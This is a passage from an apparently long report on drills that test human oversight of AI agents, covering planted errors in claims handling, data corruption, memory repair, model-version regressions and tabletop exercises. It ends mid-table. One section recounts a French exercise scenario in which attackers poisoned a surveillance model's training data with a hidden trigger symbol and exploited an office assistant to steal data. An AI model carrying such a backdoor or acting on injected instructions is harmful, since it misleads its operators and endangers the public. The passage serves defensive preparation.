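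Pistillo and colleagues give no detection rates for either scheme. In the title of a 2016 audit they cite, the US Government Accountability Office urges the airport agency to ensure that its testing data are "complete and fully used". Running the test for years evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. The precedents are good evidence that large organisations can routinely plant errors in live work, but they leave open whether doing so improves detection.

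### Planting errors in the claims office

The organisers begin with mistakes the agent has made, which they can find in complaints, audits and handlers' corrections. A set of 20 planted proposals might contain five that ignore the excess, five that pay the same invoice twice, five that apply an old policy limit and five that fail to refer a suspicious claim. If all 20 ignored the excess, handlers would soon check the excess on every claim and little else.

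A team's score depends as much on the mix of errors as on the team. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. An office that wants to compare its spring and autumn scores therefore has to keep the difficulty similar without reusing the same claims.

A second person should then work through every altered claim, without knowing where the error is, to check that the proposal is wrong and that the file contains enough information to show it. If a careful colleague with plenty of time also reaches the "wrong" figure, the organisers should drop the claim or correct their answer key. The same person should also settle some unaltered claims, because the agent's real proposals may contain mistakes nobody has noticed.

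The planted proposals enter the ordinary queue at ordinary times, in the usual format. The safest arrangement, copied from the airport screens, shows the false figure only on the handler's display and keeps the right one in the stored claim. If a handler confirms the false figure, the software holds the payment and passes the claim to a controller, who releases the correct sum the same day. The controller lists every planted claim and accounts for all of them each evening. If a real incident begins, the controller withdraws any planted claims still in the queue. Planted figures also have to stay out of performance reports and any data used to train the agent.

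Handlers should hear the result within hours, while they still remember how they reviewed the claim. A message could identify the error, the document that revealed it and the check that would have found it. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some support for this. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of them recognised a defect when they came across one, though they did not check more often. Every group received feedback, so practice with the interface may explain part of the gain.

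Quick feedback may not keep people vigilant for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, a planted error might make a claims handler more attentive to the next claim, but the effect might wear off within hours.

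Organisers can also change how people review recommendations. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which 199 participants worked with AI recommendations. Interfaces that made participants engage with the problem reduced overreliance compared with simpler explanations of the AI's advice, though participants liked those interfaces less. On one claim in twenty, the claims office could hide the agent's figure until the handler has entered her own. That would slow the work a little and give the office a regular measure of how well handlers perform unaided.

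### A misleading report in the control room

Hiding errors in some kinds of work is too risky, but organisations can use a simulation instead. TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live*, published in November 2026, describes a 40-minute exercise for television engineers, held around a table or on test equipment that is not on air. The trainee receives a mock event log, a diagram of the signal's path, part of the station's written procedure and a polished incident report drafted with AI.

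The report contains one tempting mistake, such as attributing the fault to the master clock that keeps the station's equipment in step and recommending a restart of network equipment. But the log shows that the clocks are healthy and that the first sign of trouble appears further down the signal's path. The trainee has to name three measurements that would distinguish between the possible causes and say what each should show. This is a good way to plant an error because the evidence against it is available but takes some effort to find.

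The organiser then adds pressure with a scenario in which the main playout system is failing and a backup is ready, but nobody has checked that the backup holds the current programme list. The trainee must decide whether to switch and who has the authority to order it. In a further scripted event, the picture returns, but nobody has yet checked the captions and emergency-alert equipment.

A senior engineer scores the trainee on the quality of the evidence, restraint before disruptive action, escalation to the right people and checks after recovery, but not on speed. A trainee who says "I do not know yet" while narrowing down the fault gets more credit than one who confidently restarts an important device. Afterwards the team records the wrong diagnosis, the observation that disproved it and any part of the procedure that needs correcting, then repeats the drill with another fault and another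 engineer.

TV Tech reports no results from running the exercise and does not claim that it measurably improves reliability. As in other tabletop exercises, trainees know about the failure from the start, so an organisation that can also hide errors safely in ordinary work should do that as well as run the exercise.

### What 16 out of 20 means

If handlers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 80%. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a range for the true rate. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

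Range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a team catches 16 of 20 wrong recommendations in a drill, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%. With 20 wrong recommendations per drill, a drop from 16 caught in spring to 12 in autumn could easily be due to chance.

Even a team that catches all 20 planted errors might still miss about one error in seven. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of catching all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰, which stays above 5% until m reaches about 14%. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the organisers would need 59 planted errors without a miss. To rule out one above 1%, they would need 299. At 20 a fortnight, these tests would take about six weeks and thirty weeks respectively.

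The uncertainty matters when the office compares the result with its impact tolerance of two wrong payments in a hundred. If handlers catch 80% of errors, the agent can be wrong on 10% of claims before the office exceeds that tolerance. If the true catch rate is 58%, the figure falls to about 5%, and if it is 92%, the figure rises to about 25%. These figures assume that every error is large enough to count and that handlers add none of their own. Twenty planted errors can therefore reveal a serious weakness but are too few to set a precise limit on the agent's error rate.

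The same score of 16 out of 20 can also come from one weak handler. Suppose four handlers saw five errors each, and one missed four while the others caught all of theirs. An hour spent training that one handler might solve the problem. But five errors are far too few to rank individual handlers, because differences in their scores would mostly be due to luck.

### Correct proposals that reviewers reject

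People can score well on detection rate alone by being suspicious of every recommendation. Radiology societies in several countries warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* about algorithmic aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct information. The volunteers in the face-recognition experiment caught 79% of false matches at the strictest settings, but they also failed to accept a third of the true ones. Edakoth and colleagues think the mix of nine false pairs and three true ones may have encouraged this.

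In the claims office, even a low rate of wrongly rejected proposals adds up. If 1% of the 640 proposals in an eight-hour day are wrong, handlers who catch 80% of the wrong ones stop about five. If they also reject 5% of the correct proposals, they rework about 32 claims that needed no change.

Signal detection theory, which Edakoth and colleagues use, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general readiness to reject. It measures the ability as:

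d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

Here z turns a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A person who guesses scores 0. A handler who catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct proposals scores about 2.5. If the handler rejects 30% of correct proposals instead, the score falls to about 1.4. The volunteers scored 1.8 on false matches from the loosest settings and 1.2 on those from the strictest. Handlers with a low d′ need practice or better information, but a handler with a high d′ who still lets errors through may only need to question the agent more readily.

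### Rare errors and suspicious reviewers

Most experiments contain far more errors than ordinary work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and four of the six programming tasks contained a defect. Reviewers who meet a mistake every few minutes have a reason to keep looking. When errors are rare, hours of correct proposals dull their attention, as Bainbridge described in operators who had very little happening. Participants missed most silent defects even when mistakes were frequent, so people could miss more in daily work.

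People may also change how readily they object when errors are frequent. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously shift their threshold for flagging an image when their reading list contains more cancers than usual. Reviewers who became quicker to object would catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

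Twenty planted errors in a fortnight of 6,400 claims is one in 320. Putting them all into one morning would raise the rate to one in 16 and give a result by lunchtime, but that result would probably overstate the share of errors that handlers normally catch. Such a session is still useful for training, and for finding kinds of error that handlers miss even when they are looking hard.

Suspicion can also inflate the score. Pistillo and colleagues caution that tests of this kind plausibly overstate detection in real work, because people behave differently when they think someone is testing them. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me*, after learning that a solution had failed, suspected a trap in the remaining questions and checked them more thoroughly. Spreading planted errors over months, at irregular intervals, reduces this effect but does not remove it. Unless the planted errors were harder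 to catch than the agent's real ones, organisers should read the result as closer to their reviewers' best performance than to their usual one, which makes a poor score more informative than a good one.

### Whether to tell the staff

Complete secrecy would give the most realistic figures but is hard to justify. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* gave informed consent, and an ethics committee had approved the study. Employees have no such committee and can't easily refuse. Secrecy is also unlikely to last, since the first handler who hears that a claim was false will tell the others.

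Managers should announce the drill programme, but not the timing, and explain beforehand why they plant errors, who sees the results and how long they keep them. They should report scores for the team and tell individuals privately about their own misses. If misses count against pay or promotion, claims handlers will protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, and may hide real mistakes they find later. Staff representatives can help choose the errors, as long as they do not review claims during the drill.

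Customers have not agreed to the drill either. Most people would never notice if a held payment delayed a windscreen repair by an hour, but the office should leave out a claimant who is waiting for money for emergency accommodation. TV Tech similarly forbids any exercise that interrupts a live broadcast or sends a real emergency alert. If the organisers can't reliably withdraw an error before it does harm, they should use old cases in a simulation instead.

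The office can check for the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared by comparing the share of correct proposals that handlers reject in the month before the drill and the month after. If that share rises from 5% to 10% and stays there, handlers are needlessly reworking another 32 claims a day, and the organisers should plant fewer errors or explain the results better.

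## Tests with corrupted data and changed models

If the policy table is wrong, a handler who checks the agent's proposal against the file will not catch the error, because the agent and the handler both rely on that table. When the model changes, the data stay sound, but the agent may start to fail on claims where handlers have learned to trust it. An organisation can rehearse both problems in a copy of its systems, using records and cases whose correct values it knows.

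### Where the data can go wrong

The claims agent depends on data from several places, and an accidental error in each affects payments differently.

| Where the error is | Example | How it affects a payment | What the office must repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An old import recorded repair costs without tax | The model learns to propose low sums, even for files with no error | The data, then the model, by retraining or rollback |
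| Documents the model looks up | Last year's policy wording is still in the search index | The agent finds the old wording and applies the old limit | The document and the index |
| Live feeds | A parts supplier starts sending prices in pence instead of pounds | Every new proposal uses a price 100 times too high | The conversion, and claims decided since the change |
| Agent memory | A saved note lists a garage as approved after its approval has lapsed | The agent skips a check on the garage's later invoices | The note, and any notes based on it |
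| Logs | A fault drops one entry in ten | Investigators miss some of the claims they need to reopen | The missing entries, from other records |

A model can produce wrong results from live data even when every value is accurate. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, gives the example of a laboratory that changes its analysers, its report format or its reference intervals (the ranges of results it treats as normal). The model then receives different data even though the model itself is the same. The review advises laboratories to distinguish such changes from a vendor's update to the model, since the two may need different monitoring. Drill organisers should also test them separately, changing only the data in one test and only the model in another.

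Agent memory consists of notes that an agent saves in one session and uses in later ones. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes corrupted values, stale records that survive a failed deletion, records attached to the wrong person, and summaries that distort the original notes. One bad record can produce others. The claims agent might rely on an outdated note to trust the garage with the lapsed approval, accept its invoices, and save a new note that its prices are reliable. Deleting the outdated note would leave the new one in place.

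Logs matter most after a failure, when investigators need to know when it began and which claims it affected. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied a healthcare platform that an operator without software training had built with coding agents. One audit had stopped running without reporting a failure. A separate report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If ten of 100 checks do not run and 88 of the others pass, such a report shows a pass rate of about 98% instead of 88%.

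### Corrupting a copy on purpose

Engineers first copy the policy table, the documents, the agent with its memory, and the monitors. They cut the copy's connections to the payment system, outgoing email and the live database, then attempt a test payment to check that it fails. A controller alters some records, for example by marking 300 lapsed policies as live, and keeps a sealed list of each record's old and new values. The changes should resemble accidents that could happen in the office, such as an import that runs twice. A count of live policies might reveal 300 altered records but not 20, so both are worth trying.

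Staff then process old claims on the copy at their normal pace. The controller records separately when a monitor first raises an alarm and when a person first suspects the data. The accountant who compares policies with premiums should take part alongside the claims handlers. If nobody notices the problem by an agreed time, the controller records that it went undetected, reveals it and continues the drill. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study tested her software checks in a similar way, recreating particular faults to see whether the right check failed.

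The next task is to stop every decision that depends on the bad table, which may include renewal quotes and fraud referrals as well as claims. Leach reports that several heads of security tested a kill switch and found that some of their AI services could not stop immediately and needed a series of isolation steps. This evidence is anecdotal, but an organisation can easily check its own services in a drill.

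The team then looks for the last clean version. It picks several records it knows to be wrong, because they may have gone wrong on different days, and looks them up in older backups. It halves the range each time, so searching 30 daily copies takes at most five comparisons. Todd Thiemann of the research firm Omdia told ITPro that restoring the most recent backup risks bringing the bad data back. He wants firms to show that the restored version is the right one and safe to run.

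Only an actual restore shows that a backup works. Several of the backup monitors that Ferris and Bonilla examined checked that intermediate events had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. After the restore, the team has to add back the legitimate changes made since the backup, such as new policies and cancellations. The controller uses the sealed list to count how many of the 300 records are correct again, and also counts the legitimate changes the team lost.

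Rerunning the affected decisions can cause new errors. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that a restore can repeat an action that has already taken effect outside the system, or bring back a permission that was meant to expire. In the claims office, a rerun could pay for the same repair twice, or a restored access list could let a handler who has left back into the system. The rerun should therefore produce only a list of differences between the old and new payments. A person can then order a top-up or ask for money back.

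That list also shows who is affected. Before the drill ends, the team decides who would contact underpaid claimants, which other departments used the table, and whether the firm must inform its auditor or a regulator. Staff draft the messages without sending them. The controller notes how long this takes and whether anyone present has the authority to approve the messages.

### When every backup contains the error

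Suppose an office makes a backup each night and keeps the latest seven. Corruption begins on the morning of day 0, and an accountant notices it on the morning of day 9. By then the office has only the copies from the nights of days 2 to 8, all of which contain the error. The system deleted the last clean copy, from the night before day 0, on the night of day 6, so the accountant needed to notice the error at least three days earlier for the office to restore that copy.

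If someone notices the corruption on day d, the office needs at least d + 1 nightly copies (ten in this case) for a clean one to survive. If two more days pass before anybody stops the automatic deletion of old backups, it needs twelve. In a drill, the team should stop that deletion as one of its first steps, before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

Keeping weekly copies for three months would have solved the problem with about 13 more backups. The newest clean weekly copy might be up to a week older than the corruption, so staff would have more legitimate changes to add back. Firms often set a recovery point objective, which is how much recent data they can accept losing, and may assume that nightly backups limit the loss to a day. With slow corruption, the loss includes changes made since the last clean copy, which in this case was more than nine days old.

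Seven days is an assumption in this example, and the right period depends on how long errors go unnoticed. A drill gives an estimate of that time, but it is probably too low because participants are looking for errors. The office should add a generous margin, and its lawyers should check how long it may keep personal data.

Without a clean copy, the office has to rebuild the table from other records, such as premium payments, cancellation letters or an old extract sent to a reinsurer. If a change log survives, staff may be able to use it to identify the altered policies and reopen only the claims on those. Otherwise they may have to recheck every claim decided in the nine days. At 640 claims a day, that is 5,760 claims, which would take 192 hours to check by hand at 30 an hour.

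### What it takes to repair an agent's memory

Wang and colleagues measured recovery directly, though only for agent memory. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which a faulty memory had led an agent based on GPT-4o to a wrong answer. They gave each repair method the failed run and identified the faulty memories for it. They checked whether the agent then answered correctly, and whether the fault returned when they repeated the last request with the repaired memory. The final column below combines the two results.

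| Repair method | Answer corrected | Fault returned, among corrected cases | Corrected and stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% |
| Ask a language model what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Trace the fault and rerun only affected steps the answer needs | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| Trace the fault and rerun every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% |

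Erasing everything did badly, probably because it also removed harmless memories that the agent needed. Tracing the fault and rerunning selected steps, which Wang and colleagues present as their main method, corrected the most answers at first. Rerunning every step did better when recurrence was taken into account, but it needed 24 calls to the model per case instead of about six. The selective method was weakest on stale records, where the fault came back in 78% of corrected cases. A restore drill should therefore repeat the original request after the repair, since one correct answer is weak evidence that the fault has gone.

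An organisation should expect worse results than these in practice. Wang and colleagues inserted the faults themselves, told each method which memories were faulty, and ran each configuration once. The agent also had to record which memory had influenced each step. In a second set of 50 cases, most with several faults, the selective method corrected 68%. None of the methods can undo an irreversible action, such as a payment that has left the bank.

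Earlier research offers little to compare this with. *Always-On Agents* (June 2026) found that none of 27 works on recovery reported how often it succeeded, how much stored information it lost and what it cost. ITPro's analysts and Leach give advice on the rest of the data drill, but neither source reports measurements from a restore.

### Two models with the same score

A model-change drill starts with a fixed set of cases whose answers the office has checked independently. The set should include rare claim types and past mistakes as well as ordinary work. Engineers run the old and new models on the same files and compare the results case by case. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, uses the old model as the benchmark for acceptable quality. It also warns that a prompt (the written instructions given to a model) may suit the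 old model better than the new one. Engineers should adapt the prompt first, using cases outside the fixed set, so the final comparison is fair.

Suppose the claims office tests 500 cases and each model gets 450 right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Both models score 90% because the average depends only on the number of right answers, so the new model's 30 losses and 30 gains cancel out. At 640 claims a day, the new model would get about 38 wrong that the old one would have got right, and would avoid about as many of the old one's errors.

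The losses may also be concentrated in a small group of cases. Suppose 40 of the 500 cases concern motorhomes, the old model got 36 of them right, and 25 of the 30 losses are among them. If the new model gains nothing on motorhomes, it gets only 11 of the 40 right, and accuracy there falls from 90% to 28%. Accuracy on the other 460 cases rises from 90% to 95%, so the overall average stays the same. Handlers are also less likely to catch the new errors, because they have learned to trust the agent on motorhomes.

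The office should therefore read all 30 lost answers and group them by claim type, customer and size of error. A new model that underpays 30 people by £5 may be acceptable, but one that refuses 30 valid claims is not.

### Published comparisons of model versions

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) found the same pattern in real updates to small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Yet the new version got wrong 277 of the 951 questions that the old version had answered correctly, so it must have corrected about 260 of the old version's wrong answers. The old version was right on less than a third of the questions, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. It did much better on school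 mathematics, where the update raised accuracy by 4.8 points but still lost 85 of 1,047 right answers.

Commercial models show smaller losses. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three upgrades between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 public test questions, 50 times each, to separate lasting changes from chance. Upgrades that raised the average score by up to 7.3 points still left as many as 8.3% of answers reliably worse. Where the average score fell, up to 10.7% of answers reliably improved. This is the most relevant evidence for a firm that rents a current model, although the questions tested science, mathematics and following instructions, not work with office files.

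A newer model can score higher overall but get worse at one subject. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small models 2,000 questions, ten times each, on physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall but got worse at physics, and a newer Qwen model improved overall but got worse at law. For Llama, he reports that 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably deteriorated. Another count in the paper gives higher numbers for both, so the exact shares are uncertain.

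A new model can also break the software that uses its output, even if it has lost no knowledge. In a small manual test of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found one that wrote JavaScript instead of Python, another that wrapped its output in extra data, and others that added explanations when the output should have been only code. The claims office should run the new model's proposals through a copy of its payment software to catch similar faults.

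Some differences come from chance, because the same model can answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 2023 ChatGPT models by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which repeat runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. On 500 cases, that would be 14 or 35 changed answers with the same model, though some might still be right. The office should run the old model twice to measure this variation before it attributes differences to the new model. A single run per version is also unreliable. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, it missed 42% of the questions whose answers had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it showed were noise. He estimates that three runs per question give reasonably stable results.

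### Changes nobody announced

The office can run this drill only if it knows the model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to its possible first words. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models run by hosting companies and none at OpenAI. Hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

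The method cannot show whether a change makes answers worse, and no provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. It also works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, which 23% of the services available through one large gateway did. For other services, the office could run 50 of its known cases every morning. If either check raised an alarm, the office would have reason to rerun all 500 cases.

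Studies that put the same questions to AI products again later have found large differences in behaviour, even though the products' names had not changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, used through the same interface, behaved very differently in early October than in mid-August. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, researchers put 12 medical scenarios to three chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four, some for the better and some for the worse. The chatbots' versions had changed in between, and chance may explain part of the difference.

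### Limited release and rollback

If the new model passes, the office can give it a small share of real claims. For changes to prompts rather than models, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if results get worse. At the office, 10% of traffic for two days would be 128 claims, including about ten for motorhomes. The overall error rate would probably look normal, since both models are wrong on 10% of claims. It would be safer for the office to run both models on all 128 claims and examine every disagreement.

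A rollback drill sends the trial claims back to the old model and measures the time until known cases are processed correctly. The office needs the old prompt and settings as well as the old model, and Leach advises firms to keep versions of all of them. The office still needs to review payments the new model has already influenced and any notes it has saved in the agent's memory. Automatic rollback also needs limits. In Ferris and Bonilla's case, a monitor wrongly flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. A sensible rule would be to allow one automatic attempt and then call a person.

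The evidence for keeping the old model for difficult cases is weak. In three trials, Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of cases most at risk of a lost answer back to the old version. Accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 percentage points, and the last figure amounts to three of 164 programming tasks.

### When the provider no longer offers the old model

An organisation can roll back to an earlier model only if the provider still runs it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Reviewers of a sample classed 40% of the late changes as repairs and 45% as planned work, so not all of that software had broken. One tool that did break, which identified dog breeds, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 11% of the changes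 added any automatic check, so most developers apparently replaced the model without adding a test of the new one.

Longer notice seems to help. With about 60 days' notice, between 79% and 97% of the changes came late, compared with 14% for an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice. The 14% may rise, because Kim collected the data only about a month after that service closed, and on average 27% of late fixes arrive within a month. If its users follow the same pattern, the final share would be nearer 40%, still well below 79%.

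The most useful preparation is to run all 500 cases through the old model several times and save its answers while it is still available. The office can then compare any later model with those answers, although it won't be able to test the old model on new types of claim. If the replacement fails on motorhomes, the office can send those claims to handlers or a rules program and use the new model for the rest. Leach recommends contracts that require notice of model changes and a tested way to leave the provider, but this too is guidance unsupported by results.

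An organisation that must always be able to return to an earlier version of a model can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep the files. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a study across several hospitals, suggests freezing the version and testing again before any upgrade. Newer models scored higher on average in that study but varied so much that release date was a poor guide to quality. The changes Chauvin and colleagues detected suggest that renting the same open-weight model from a hosting company gives less protection. Anthropic has promised, according to Kim, to preserve the weights of its retired models, but that does not give customers access to them.

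## What tabletop exercises have found

In the claims office, the IT lead might expect the claims manager to order a rollback, while the manager waits for IT to confirm a fault. A tabletop exercise can reveal this misunderstanding because participants have to say what they would do and on whose authority.

### How an exercise runs

The organisers begin with an objective they can check afterwards, such as "Find out who can stop the claims agent, and whether they would do so within 30 minutes of a credible warning", rather than one as vague as "Improve readiness for AI incidents". They can also use the specific objective to decide whom to invite.

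Afnic, which manages France's .fr internet addresses, describes a French cyberattack exercise held in September 2025 that did not involve AI. The organisers wrote the injects (the events and messages given to players) and played the people whom the players would have called in a real crisis. The players played themselves, and others observed. The material included a social media post blaming Russian or Chinese hackers, the kind of confident guess people make before the cause is known.

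The people who evaluate an exercise should not take part in it. Someone arguing for a decision can't easily record how the group reached it, and a manager who wrote the plan has a reason to judge it favourably. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, offers a general exercise kit with templates for a timeline of injects, a logbook and an observation grid, along with guides to the reviews held afterwards.

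The logbook is most useful when it records the reason for each decision. At 10.20, for example, the note-taker might write that the claims manager kept the agent running because she believed the office could recall payments until 4 p.m. After the session, somebody checks the deadline with the bank. If it is actually noon, the team has found a dangerous assumption.

Group discussion can hide disagreement, because people adjust their answers to match whoever speaks first. A facilitator can avoid this by asking all the players to write down, before anyone speaks, who is allowed to stop the agent. If six players name three different people, the organisers learn within five minutes that the players disagree about this.

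### Two American exercises on AI attacks

On 13 June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. CyberScoop (2024) reported that cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

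CISA described the scenario only as a cybersecurity incident involving a system that uses AI. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that the agency routinely keeps scenario details private. Clayton Romans, a CISA official whose team ran the event, told FedScoop that one aim was to give new and established AI companies a common vocabulary. The aim is modest but sensible, since an engineer and a lawyer may mean different things by "incident".

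A second exercise brought more than 90 experts to the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI models. Financial firms took part this time. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants tested a draft playbook for cooperation between government and industry during AI security incidents. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025.

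A tabletop is a good way to test a draft, because participants can find an ambiguous step or a missing contact while it is still easy to correct. But in its accounts of the two exercises, CISA gives the aims and not what participants got wrong or which parts of the draft changed as a result. The press release for the first exercise includes a lot of praise from participating companies, several of which sell AI security products.

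Joseph Lucas, who works in AI security and supports CISA's AI tabletop programme, reviewed the exercise in a blog post, *Thoughts*. He thought CISA had run it well but objected that "information sharing" was too broad a problem. He said organisers should ask what particular information each party lacks and why nobody provides it. He suggested that the channels may already exist, and that companies may stay silent because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits. A group set up to share information can include a firm's customers, suppliers and competitors.

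The claims office can apply this criticism directly. If the facilitator asks whether the players would tell the model's provider about wrong payments, they will all say yes. The facilitator should instead ask which claim files they would send, who would remove the claimants' names, and who could approve sending the files before noon. If the legal department replies that no claim file may leave the company, the team has found an obstacle that the general question would not have revealed.

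### The French airport exercise

Lucas also asked whether an AI security incident differs from any other cybersecurity incident. His first impression was that existing procedures could be adapted. ANSSI let a much larger group consider the same question on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris.

ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, with 50 facilitators and observers. ANSSI mixed AI specialists, security specialists and crisis managers in each room because it believed the AI and security communities were not working together enough. Two facilitators led each room, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security. They revealed the scenario in stages and used eleven questions to guide the discussion.

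The scenario involved a fictional AI supplier and two of its customers. In the first part, attackers exploited a known weakness in the supplier's office assistant to steal confidential data from a financial company. In the second, a state-backed attacker had earlier broken into the supplier and poisoned the training data for a video-surveillance model by planting examples that taught it a hidden fault. An airport then put the model into service. When the attacker showed the cameras a particular symbol, the model began to behave erratically, and the airport was evacuated because of a false alarm. ANSSI's briefing for facilitators marks stages of the story at 2.30, 4.00 and 5.00 p.m., which suggests that the exercise lasted at least two and a half hours.

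ANSSI's summary of the discussions, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, reports that participants widely recommended disconnecting a compromised AI system from the internet but leaving its power on so that investigators could still examine it. That advice suits an airport with its own machines, but the claims office rents its model, so it would have to save its own logs and the agent's notes instead.

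Participants also warned that an attack on an AI system can be hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction. ANSSI's report recommends preparing manual procedures to replace AI in critical processes, adding AI staff to the crisis team, and giving early training to press officers who would have to explain an AI failure. Because retraining a model is expensive, the report also suggests replacing a faulty one temporarily.

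The summary contradicts itself on whether AI needs a new kind of crisis plan. One answer first calls for a significant overhaul, then concludes that no fundamental rethink is necessary. The most likely explanation is that the writers combined notes from groups that disagreed. ANSSI's main report takes the milder view that existing crisis arrangements apply to AI but must include it explicitly.

The milder view seems right about who leads the response and who speaks to customers, but is less convincing about how the response begins. A cybersecurity plan usually starts with a security alert, and a silent failure would not set one off. The claims office's plan would therefore need another trigger, such as a jump in the average payment.

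The French recommendations are expert opinion, and ANSSI states that they do not commit the participants or the organisers. Its headline figures cover attendance and 57 press articles, but not performance. None of the eleven questions was about how many people the airport would need to watch its cameras without the AI. The recommendation to have manual procedures is sensible, but it is not based on observing anyone try to work manually.

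The French exercise, like the American ones, was about attackers. So was a three-hour session for financial firms in London in June 2025, which FINOS's *GenAI Tabletop Exercise (TTX) for FSIs* advertised as simulating a realistic cyber threat to AI infrastructure. An organisation more worried about a provider's outage or an accidental error in its data will have to write much of its own scenario.

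### Taking away the first answer

Three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France were about a national crisis, but they show how a drill can make an early response stop working partway through. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND Europe, describes sessions in which 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so ministers could put pressure on its developer. In the second turn, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, and that pressure no longer helped.

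Organisers can use the same device to test how far a plan depends on one solution. In the first turn, the claims agent fails and the team switches to a second model. In the second, that model makes the same wrong payments because the error is in the shared policy table. A team that planned only for a provider's failure has to decide whether to suspend all payments.

The officials also spent time debating whether they faced a crisis at all, because they had no agreed threshold for declaring one. A tabletop can reveal participants' own behaviour like this fairly directly, but other conclusions are weaker. For example, Shamir and colleagues report that participants found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings, but nobody in the room had to follow the advice. Running the same scenario with three groups makes it less likely that one forceful participant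 produced the results, though a shared script can still steer every group towards the same topics.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers are also privately working through scenarios in which an AI system disrupts services such as power or telecommunications, according to an Axios report cited in *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026). OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, but the Tom's Hardware article gives no findings.

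### Sharpening a ready-made scenario

*Test your scenario* (2026), from the Australian government's National AI Centre, offers free 60-minute tabletop exercises for organisations that use AI or plan to. The Centre says that players need no technical knowledge and that a mix of roles works best. The exercises are meant to reveal gaps in policies and decision-making, and each ends with a list of actions.

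One of the three scenarios is called "The Invisible Shortlist". The version below shares only its title with the original. In this version, a warehouse company uses an AI tool to choose which job applicants to interview, and the exercise begins at 10 a.m.

| Minute | What the facilitator announces | What the team must decide |
|---|---|---|
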